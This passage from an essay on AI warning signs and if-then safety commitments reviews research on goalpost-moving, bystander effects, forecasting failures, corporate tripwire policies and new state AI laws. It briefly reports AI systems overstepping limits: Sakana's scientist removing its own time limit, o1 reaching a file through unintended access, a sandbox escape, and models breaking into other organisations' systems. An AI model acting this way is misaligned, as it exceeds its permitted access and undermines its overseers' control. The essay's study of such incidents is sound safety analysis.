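| Davis and Morgenstern on Winograd schemas | Yes, 2019 | No | Programs can solve them without common sense | Yes |
| Chollet on ARC-AGI | Probably, 2024 | Yes | – | – |
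| Etzioni's four signs | One clearly, three partly | Unclear | None | – |
| Christiano on olympiad gold | Yes, 2025 | He conceded, but published no new estimates | None | – |
| Caplan on exams | Partly, 2023 | Yes, before it was due | – | – |
| Vitor on image prompts | Yes, 2025 | He conceded | – | – |
| Biosecurity experts on the virology test | Yes, 2025 | Unknown | Nobody asked them again | – |
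| Anthropic on weapons | It could not rule this out, 2025 | Yes, with a gap in the filters | It had not noticed the gap | – |
| Anthropic on automated research | Yes, under revised wording, 2026 | No, it had withdrawn the implied pause | Rivals would not pause | Mostly |
| OpenAI on critical cyberattacks | Yes, 2026 | Partly | Unclear | – |
| Google DeepMind's alerts | Yes, 2025 | Yes, but only a plan was due | – | – |

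Four of the answers to the second question are a clear no, and in all four the reason given was at least partly available before the event. But only Johnson clearly moved the goalposts. Hofstadter gave up his theory before Kasparov lost, Davis and Morgenstern credited the critics who had warned them, and Anthropic changed its policy before it declared the threshold met. So a reason that was available before the event is grounds for suspicion, but when the speaker gave it and whether they admitted a mistake also matter.

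Actions were easier to check than beliefs. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had delayed a training run, but only Christiano knows whether he changed his beliefs as he had promised.

Precise wording mostly helped settle whether a warning sign had arrived. The Winograd schemas and the virology test both had clear scores, so few people could deny that machines had reached them. But the promised response did not follow for the Winograd schemas, and nobody found out whether it did for the virology test.

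People seem to have been more willing to concede when they had a named opponent. Both people who lost a finished bet conceded, and the stakes were $100 and a unit of "epistemic credit", so money can't have been the main reason. Johnson and Etzioni had also made their claims in public, but neither had a betting opponent.

Anthropic is the clearest example of how the burden of keeping a promise affects whether it is kept. Of two promises in the same policy, the company kept the one that required expensive safeguards and withdrew the one that might have stopped its work indefinitely. The comparison is imperfect because the second promise's threshold was also harder to measure. This burden cannot explain why people with little to lose also set their warning signs aside, but psychology may help explain it.

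### Changing what counts as human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the AI effect when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. Santoro recalls in Simmons (2023), *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, that people who discussed its victories often seemed defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. He and Monin ran five studies, with 5,111 participants in total, to see whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human.

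The researchers began with 20 human attributes. People thought AI shared ten of them to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as holding beliefs, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. They rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the rest.

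In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who read about trees did. Further studies tested whether the effect came from thinking of any non-human thing in human terms, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect. Simmons and the researchers' summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, report the direction of the change but not its size.

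Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but participants did not. Readers who had just learned how good machines were at logic still considered logic as essential as before. Participants therefore showed only half of the AI effect as people usually describe it, putting more weight on what machines seemed to lack without discounting what machines could do.

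The pattern extends to how people judge one another's work. In a preregistered experiment, whose plan was recorded in advance, *Moving the Goal Posts* compared people who first evaluated an AI-made sculpture with people who saw only human-made ones. When the first group later rated a human-made sculpture, they gave more importance to criteria that apply less well to AI. The researchers found a similar shift in Reddit's art forums and in reviews on the art site Artnet after ChatGPT's release. This is weaker evidence that AI caused the shift, since much else changed in the art world at the same time.

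People also devalue art labelled as AI-made even when they say they cannot tell it from human art, according to *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*. But Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that contact with AI can make human abilities seem either more or less special.

These experiments make it more plausible that Johnson and others changed their standards partly because a machine had met them. But the researchers compared different groups of people and did not ask anyone to commit to a standard beforehand, so the experiments don't show anyone abandoning a standard they had stated. The researchers also didn't measure beliefs about risk, and someone can decide that love is the essence of humanity and still expect AI to help a terrorist make a virus. Santoro and Monin collected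 their data before ChatGPT appeared, so they could not test whether people who use such systems every day still react this way.

### Waiting for other people to react

People may also notice the sign but fear looking foolish if they respond. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who glanced at it and went back to their forms.

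Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each person had acted independently with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, the chance that at least one person in a group would do so was

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Five of the eight groups did nothing, even as the smoke made them cough. Each person was probably trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so everyone saw calm faces.

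Yudkowsky based an argument about AI on this experiment in 2017. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look silly for leaving. He argued that no event will make it socially acceptable in this way to worry about artificial general intelligence, because every sign before it arrives will be open to dispute. He concluded that people who wait for such an event will wait too long.

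The experimental evidence for the bystander effect is fairly solid. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. But the effect depends on the situation. In an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues, reported by The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and plainly dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%. *The Bystander-Effect*, a 2011 review by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, also found that other people's presence did not reduce helping in certain dangerous emergencies.

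Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because he expects the signs of AI danger to stay ambiguous. The question is whether an unmistakable sign will come early enough to be useful. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, which is slight evidence that one might.

Some people and institutions did respond, which counts against a broad reading of his argument, in which nobody acts until everyone agrees. Caplan changed his mind about AI without waiting for other economists, and Aaronson took a job in AI safety before critics found his old podcast. Anthropic put its weapons safeguards in place while still unsure they were necessary. It had decided beforehand what to do and who would judge the evidence, so nobody had to wait to see how others reacted. Fire alarms also rely on preparation, since most people have practised leaving a building since childhood.

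Still, none of these events persuaded everyone that powerful AI was close, or even that it was dangerous. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol came closest to a public alarm, but South Korea's government treated it as a reason to catch up in AI.

Fear of embarrassment also explains some cases poorly. A student who leaves a smoky room is safer even if the others stay, but a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, as Anthropic argued. Each company could therefore have a reason to wait for the others even if all of them agreed about the danger.

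### Explaining a failed prediction

Tetlock studied how experts respond when events contradict their forecasts. He collected forecasts about world politics in the late 1980s and went back to the same experts once the outcomes were known. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a chapter on this research, is especially relevant to AI warning signs because the forecasts were conditional.

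Most of the experts in Tetlock's study who had been wrong did not seriously change their beliefs. Some had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian, and said the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Some had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa, and said it might have done so without Nelson Mandela and F. W. de Klerk. Experts tended to keep their old confidence if they defended themselves strongly, and to lower it if they did not. Those who had been more confident used more defences. Tetlock did not call every defence a bias, because some may have been correct.

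AI offers an example of each of the main defenses for a failed forecast. Simon could have said that only his timing was off, since a computer beat the world chess champion 30 years after his deadline, but he admitted that the forecast had failed and said what he had overlooked. Alexander counted close calls as successes when he declared victory too early in 2022.

Christiano said that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which came close to saying he had been unlucky. That explanation is reasonable once, since a good forecaster should see a result that high about one time in ten, but it becomes less believable with repetition. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could have been unlucky on one AI question, but they underestimated progress on all four, which suggests that they were wrong about its pace.

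Tetlock found another defence when he presented experts with alternative histories that threatened their theories. For example, he asked what would have happened if Germany had kept bombing British airfields in 1940. The experts most often accepted that events could have gone differently but denied that this would have changed the larger outcome. Johnson did much the same in his second article on Go.

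People can also fit one event to opposite views. Tetlock says in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that neither liberals nor conservatives had foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet virtually everybody felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives said that American pressure had driven the Soviets to change. Alexander and Marcus each found support for his own view in GPT-4o's images. This is easy when nobody has written down how likely the event would be on each view. According to CXO Advisory, Tetlock also found that experts generally set their probabilities as if they were certainly right and their rivals wrong. Someone who does that has no estimate of what would happen if their rivals were right, so they can't tell how much a surprise should change their view.

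Some speakers may have had no settled belief to defend. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot could not put away dishes without breaking them, and the other said no program would get 80 or 90% of Winograd schemas right. The second forecast seems to have been narrowly correct, since the two years ended around October 2018 and the first score of 90% came in November 2019. But most of the panel could not give a two-year forecast, even though they had offered a view about the next several decades.

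A survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to replace human workers, using two wordings that mean nearly the same thing. Researchers asked about "all occupations" gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked about "every task" gave the same chance within 44 years. Part of the difference may arise because the first group had already estimated dates for several particular occupations and may have wanted to give a later date for the last occupation. Even so, forecasts that can differ by 77 years depending on the wording are unlikely to change in any orderly way when a warning sign arrives.

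### Milestones that look unimpressive up close

In Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Alexander argues instead that the milestones do arrive, but "in the most ambiguous way possible". This explanation doesn't require anyone to be defensive or embarrassed.

He discusses two events from 2024 that would once have sounded alarming. Sakana AI's first automated scientist ran out of time on a task and edited its own code to remove the time limit. But its coding tool worked by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so deleting the limit was the obvious reply. OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a protected file, but had set up the test so badly that the file was out of reach. The model got the file anyway, through a part of the computer it was not supposed to be able to access. OpenAI called this behaviour benign, but acknowledged that it had elements of power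 seeking.

Alexander recalls that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users, act in ways its makers had not intended, rewrite its own code, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done all of these things, and each time the details made the behavior seem dull. He suspects that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", and adds that he cannot say this reaction is wrong.

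He considers three explanations: intelligence is easier to imitate than people thought, people are too proud to credit machines with it, or intelligence is made of parts that never look intelligent up close. He accepts all three but leans towards the last, which is close to McDermott's argument about Deep Blue. He also observes that advances that tend to look like mere tricks on their own look more like evidence, when taken together, that people have been moving the goalposts.

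Several warning signs can together justify a large change in someone's estimate even when each justifies only a small one. Suppose someone gives a worrying hypothesis a 10% chance, and five milestones arrive, each 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true. The first should raise the estimate to about 14%, a change small enough to ignore. If the milestones are independent, all five together multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the estimate to 46%. Someone who ignores each small change will still be at 10%. Real milestones overlap, so the total increase would be smaller, though still more than zero.

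One part of Alexander's account has held up well. He predicted that a later version of Sakana's system would write a paper that met a real journal's standards, and that nobody would be convinced of anything. The following year, one of the system's papers scored well enough for a workshop, which has lower standards than a journal, and the debate about machine intelligence went on much as before. Alexander is less fair to the researchers behind the Winograd schemas. He remembers them blaming contaminated training data, but Davis and Morgenstern openly admitted their mistake.

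The events of 2026 are a harder test of Alexander's account. Etzioni and Tegmark could still disagree about whether a model's escape from a sandbox was rogue AI or human error, the ambiguity he described. But OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in suggests at least one thing still seemed scary after a real AI had done it.

### When setting a sign aside is correct

In many cases the missing response may have been right, because the event showed that the test was bad, although all these explanations treat it as a failure. Yudkowsky, who thinks people are too slow to worry, gives one of the best arguments for this. People are unsure how much intelligence each impressive task requires, and some tasks have shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Machines will tend to do those tasks first, so the first milestones that machines reach will be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.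 A sensible observer should then learn more about the task than about AI.

In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It was a student project of about 960 lines of code that recognised a few common types of question and guessed at the others. IQ tests work for people because someone who is good at one kind of problem tends to be good at others. The program had no such general ability, so anyone who had named an average IQ score as a warning sign would have been right to withdraw it.

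But this argument weakens as one system meets more of the signs. Deep Blue could only play chess, so a shortcut in chess explained everything it did. GPT-4 did well on WinoGrande, Caplan's exam, the American college entrance test and short Turing tests, and a separate shortcut for each is much less likely than one shortcut for one game. Yudkowsky himself took AlphaGo more seriously than Deep Blue because its methods looked more general.

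Defenders of the revisions reply that developers can most easily train AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that benchmarks need checkable answers too. A model could therefore pass dozens of tests and still be poor at work that is hard to score. This shared bias is a good reason to discount a whole series of passes, and it fits METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations. If they are right, AI should keep lagging at tasks without clear answers, so anyone who relies on this reply should become less confident in it if that gap closes.

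The argument also doesn't help much when the named event is itself harmful. Deep Blue's victory hurt nobody, so it mattered only for what it implied about other abilities. But a model that can break into well-protected computers without human help is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing. If the task turns out to have been easier than anyone thought, there is more reason to worry, because other models will soon be able to do it too.

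## How to write an if-then commitment that holds

A company writing a safety policy can prepare for many of these problems by choosing a warning sign that will be hard to explain away, letting someone else decide whether the sign has arrived, and attaching serious consequences to breaking the promise. Each precaution has drawbacks, and together they may commit the company to a rule that turns out to be wrong.

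### Karnofsky's proposal

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, explained how if-then commitments could work. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability must have. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the model until they are. Karnofsky thought people could accept this even if they disagreed about how soon dangerous AI would arrive, because anyone who thought it was far off would expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

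His main example is a model that advises someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. If the company cannot meet both conditions, it should not even keep the model.

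Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has this ability, because it would involve making and releasing a weapon. Karnofsky suggested more practical substitutes. Researchers can give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, as Active Site later did, or have a human expert play the AI to learn where advice helps most. They can also ask the model written questions, which are better at ruling the ability out than at confirming it. To test the safeguards, a red team tries to get around them and approves them only if it can't.

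Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, added the idea of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes these, no practical test remains that could show it is safe, so the company should act as if the model has the dangerous capability. He also wanted to reserve tripwires for dangers that could cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and whose safeguards are hard to build, since a company can adopt a quick, cheap safeguard without waiting for a tripwire.

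Karnofsky expected companies to start with voluntary promises, standards bodies and outside auditors to get involved next, and regulators then to turn what had worked into law, perhaps after about two years. He warned that "one should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing" towards large commercial opportunities. Anthropic later withdrew its implied commitment to pause, which supports his warning.

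### Why a sincere promise can fail later

Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that crosses a dangerous threshold. The promise immediately earns it trust worth 40 units. Holding back a model would lose it 100 units, but the company sees only a 25% chance that a model will ever cross the threshold, so its expected loss is 25. It gains by making the promise and can fully intend to keep it. If a model then crosses the threshold, the company has already received the 40 units and would lose the full 100 by keeping its promise.

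Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that was best in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether it was wise. Governments face the same problem with patents. They promise inventors a monopoly to encourage research, but once a drug exists, they could make it cheaper by cancelling the patent.

A penalty can keep the company to its word. Suppose a proven breach would cost it 300 in fines, lawsuits and lost trust. If outsiders could prove a breach with probability 0.2, the expected penalty is

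0.2 × 300 = 60

This expected penalty is less than the 100 that responding would cost, so the company breaks its promise. At a probability of 0.6, the expected penalty is 180, and the company keeps its promise. The company breaks even at a probability of one in three.

Outsiders can prove a breach only if the commitment is worded clearly enough to settle whether the model crossed the threshold and they can see the evidence. The table uses invented probabilities to show what happens when either condition is missing.

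| Threshold | Who tests the model | Chance the wording settles it | Chance outsiders see the evidence | Chance of proof | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Outsiders | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 180 |
| Clear | The company | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 120 |
| Vague | Outsiders | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 90 |
| Vague | The company | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60 |

With these numbers, vague wording alone is enough to break the promise, but self-assessment alone is not quite enough. The company can choose the more convenient reading of an ambiguous sentence, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, without having to lie.

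Whether the promise holds also depends on the cost of responding. If that cost fell to 50, the promise would hold even with a 0.2 chance of proof. If it rose to 400, because rivals would take the company's customers during a pause, the promise would fail even if proof were certain. Anthropic described roughly this situation when it dropped the implied pause.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the gains from breaking a promise may grow enormously as AI improves, so a penalty that once looked large may become trivial by comparison. The people who made the promise may also leave or change their minds. Both problems also apply to AI companies, and the first is a reason to set penalties as a share of revenue instead of a fixed sum.

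The calculation also assumes that companies care only about costs. Some leaders will keep a promise at a loss, but outsiders cannot know in advance which ones.

### Bank capital and budget deficits

Governments have tried to solve this problem with triggers that oblige officials to act. In 1991, *Bank Supervision*, a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases involving troubled banks. It called for a "tripwire system" that would require them to act. Congress introduced a rule called prompt corrective action the same year. Its trigger is a bank's capital ratio, roughly the owners' money in the bank as a share of its assets. As the ratio falls, regulators must restrict what the bank does and demand a plan to restore the ratio. *Fixing prompt corrective action* explains that they must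 deal with a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days, usually by closing or selling it.

Regulators generally did what the rule required. In a 2007 review, GAO found that they had identified the weak banks, demanded plans and moved to close or sell those that could not recover. The number of undercapitalised institutions fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, though a strong economy explains part of the drop.

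The rule did much worse in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures since 2007, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. American Banker reported GAO's finding that the rule had done little to limit those losses, because problems with loans, earnings or management usually appear before capital falls. *Fixing prompt corrective action* adds that the average loss rate on failed banks was higher than before the rule existed. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule, since the crisis was unusually severe.

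Regulators often saw the earlier signs but had no duty to act on them. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that officials had identified many concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, but issued no enforcement actions before the banks failed in 2023. According to GAO, both banks had strong capital measures in 2022, so those measures gave no warning. GAO had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers besides capital, and the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that regulators did so but added none. In November 2024, GAO was still waiting for the Federal Reserve to write measurable criteria for taking stronger action.

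The European Union's deficit rule failed for a different reason. Its threshold was clear, but the finance ministers who enforced it were judging one another's countries, and any of those countries might be judged next. The rule limits a member state's annual budget deficit to 3% of its economic output, and countries that use the euro can be fined if they persistently exceed the limit. Germany had pressed for strict enforcement in the 1990s, but by 2003 the data showed that both Germany and France were over the limit. The European Commission asked the ministers to move the two countries a step closer to sanctions, and the ministers suspended the procedure instead. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004 but accepted that the Commission's recommendations could fail for lack of votes, and governments loosened the rule in 2005.

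Parts of these cases don't transfer to AI. Regulators know how to close a bank and have an insurance fund to pay depositors, but nobody has a response to automated AI research that is as well tested. Capital ratios also rest on long-established accounting rules, while most tests of dangerous AI abilities are only a few years old. Still, the bank rule shows that officials will usually carry out a clear duty when they don't suffer the consequences themselves, but that the duty achieves little if it takes effect late. The deficit rule shows that clear wording cannot make up for having violations judged by people who expect to need leniency themselves.

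### Choosing the sign and the judge

Measurable wording makes a breach easier to prove. Karnofsky criticised company policies for phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which are open to interpretation. A result can still be inconclusive when the threshold is a number. Novices using language models in the Active Site trial had a 5.2% success rate, below Karnofsky's 10% threshold, but with only 77 people, the 95% confidence interval reaches about 13%. Even if the tasks had been a perfect substitute for making a weapon, the trial could not have ruled out that the models exceeded the threshold. A commitment should specify in advance what happens when a result is inconclusive, as version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy did.

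Developers can comply with the wording of a precise commitment even when the danger is one it doesn't cover, as the virology test showed. One remedy is to add a duty to act on other strong evidence, though this makes the commitment somewhat vaguer.

Measurable tests are also getting harder to build. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), then METR's policy director, described research tasks that METR had designed to take a person eight hours. Language models already did roughly as well on them as people did in the first two hours. As models improve, companies will find it harder to argue that a model is safe because it fails a test. Painter suggested that some triggers might have to rely on incident reports or on how much people use AI in research.

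An early warning threshold would address the weakness of the bank rule. How early it should be depends on how fast AI is improving. If safeguards take six months to build and the relevant ability doubles every four months, the ability will grow by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

while the company builds them. The early threshold therefore has to be at about a third of the dangerous level. The cost is that the company may pay for safeguards it never needs. It also has to promise more than a plan at this stage, or it may use up the extra time without building anything.

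An outside judge makes it more likely that someone will see the evidence and, unlike the company, has no product to release. But few people can evaluate these models well, and giving them access puts trade secrets at risk. Outside judges also depend on the company for that access. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, but only with evidence that Anthropic allowed it to see and publish. A judge would be more independent if they served a fixed term and the company could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

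### Choosing the response

Companies are more likely to keep promises they can afford. Painter mentioned AI companies with fewer than 30 employees. Such a company might have to stop all its research and put everyone on security to meet the stricter standards. Cheaper security tools would make such promises easier to keep. Committing in advance can also help, because managers who know that weak security could delay their next model have a reason to hire security staff early.

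Companies may promise only what is easy. Google DeepMind's alerts required a response plan, which is achievable but protects nobody by itself. It is better to attach modest duties to the early threshold and reserve the more demanding ones for stronger evidence.

An escape clause based on rivals' conduct, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies and the one Karnofsky suggested, can limit how much a company gives up by responding to a warning sign. The clause makes a promise more believable, because few people would expect a company to let careless rivals overtake it indefinitely. But if several companies are close in ability, each can use another's conduct as a reason to invoke the clause, and all the promises may lapse together. The clause should therefore apply only when an outside judge confirms what the rival has done, and should release the company only from duties that the rival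 has made pointless. For instance, if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without filters, filtering one's own model protects people less, but guarding its weights may still keep a better model away from criminals.

### Changing the promise

If-then commitments need some flexibility. In 2024 Karnofsky expected that many of the then-current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. The bank rule shows the problem with rigidity, since it still relied on capital alone more than 30 years after Congress passed it. But a promise does very little if the company can change it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

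One solution is to register in advance the reasons that would justify changing a commitment, as forecasters register their predictions. A company could announce, for example, that it will raise a threshold if two large trials show that novices gain nothing from its models. If it later raises the threshold for that reason, nobody can fairly accuse it of changing the rules to suit itself. But nobody can list every good reason in advance, so some justified changes will still look suspicious.

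A public record of changes takes little effort to keep. Anthropic's record let critics see when and how the company had weakened its policy, though it did not prevent the weakening. A breach of a secret commitment is almost impossible to prove. In August 2026 the US government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the framework was not public. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged President Trump to release it.

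The best compromise is probably to let companies tighten a commitment immediately but loosen it only after six months' public notice, and never for a model already in testing. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. The drawback is that a company may spend six months maintaining a precaution it has good reason to think useless. An outside judge could waive the wait in a clear case.

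Some warning signs arrived before anyone had promised a response. One proposal for these is the retroactive if-then commitment, in which people ask what they would have promised a few years ago, for example to pause AI development if a model seemed to deceive its makers, and then act as if they had promised it. This is a useful exercise for anyone who got used to each new ability as it came. But people would choose the old promise knowing what has happened since, and nobody can check what they would really have said. The proposed pause would also last at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards, which they may never do. It is fairer to hold people to what they actually wrote, such as Etzioni's 2020 statement that there would be time to design off-switches.

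### What the new laws require

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three ways to enforce if-then commitments: leave them voluntary, have governments require companies to write and keep their own, or have governments write them. It preferred the second, arguing that too little was known to fix particular thresholds in law. California, New York and Illinois have largely taken the second approach.

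California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework with its own thresholds and safeguards, and to "comply with" it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The law therefore requires a response, but the company chooses it. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. Vague wording weakens this rule, because a company can argue that its reading was reasonable. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, to satisfy the bill's opponents.

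New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models (2026)*, the governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act lets a new state office make further rules, which could be quicker than passing new laws. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers must publish reports on their models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but left out third-party audits.

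Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). If a company has not substantially complied with the law, the auditor must explain each deviation, and the company must publish the report, with any redactions, within 30 days. However, NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors check each company against its own standards, so a company with weak promises could pass easily.

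The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The six companies also agreed to set standards together, which may recreate the problem of finance ministers judging one another. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described its mention of future laws as vague. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

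| Measure | Must a company respond at a threshold? | Main disclosures | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, as its own framework specifies | Framework, changes, risk summaries, incidents | State enforcement, no required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, as its own safety plan specifies | Safety plan, model reports, incidents | State enforcement, no required audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, as its own framework specifies, from 2028 | Much the same, plus the audit report | Annual audit and state enforcement |
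| White House accord | No, only a general promise to fix problems | A roadmap for safety controls | An auditor the company hires |

The fines are too small to deter a large company by themselves. Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so $3 million is at most about two days' revenue. The audits matter more because they make a breach easier to prove, and investors and customers can then cost the company much more than the fines. But a company that must by law comply with whatever it publishes has a reason to publish less. Governments may eventually need to set minimum commitments, despite the risk of choosing the wrong ones.

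### Rewriting a weak claim

Amodei wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing that companies could build powerful AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders cannot observe that belief, and stopping might cost more than any penalty for breaking the promise. A stronger version would promise a smaller response to an event that people can check:

> If one of our models enters another organisation's computer systems without permission, we will suspend training of our most advanced models within 72 hours. An outside evaluator, which we cannot dismiss during its term, will have access to our full logs, decide whether an event counts, and publish its decision within two weeks. We will resume training once the evaluator has recreated the conditions of the incident 100 times without another break-in. We may resume earlier only if the evaluator confirms that a competitor is training a more capable model without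 comparable safeguards, and we will publish our reasons that day. We may tighten this commitment at any time, but may loosen it only after six months' public notice and never during a suspension.

The warning sign is an incident, as Painter suggested, so the company cannot dismiss it as an artificial test. It is also realistic. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The response resembles what OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, so a leading company can afford at least a short version of it. The 100 trials give the suspension a clear end. If the model still broke in 3% of the time, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no break-in would be

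0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The new wording has drawbacks too. A harmless accident could halt expensive work. A company might also look less hard for incidents if each one could trigger a suspension, so the evaluator needs the full logs. The wording would not cover dangers that involve no break-in, such as AI research speeding up beyond anyone's control, so Anthropic would need other commitments for those. It commits Anthropic to much less than Amodei's sentence does, but Anthropic would be more likely to follow it.
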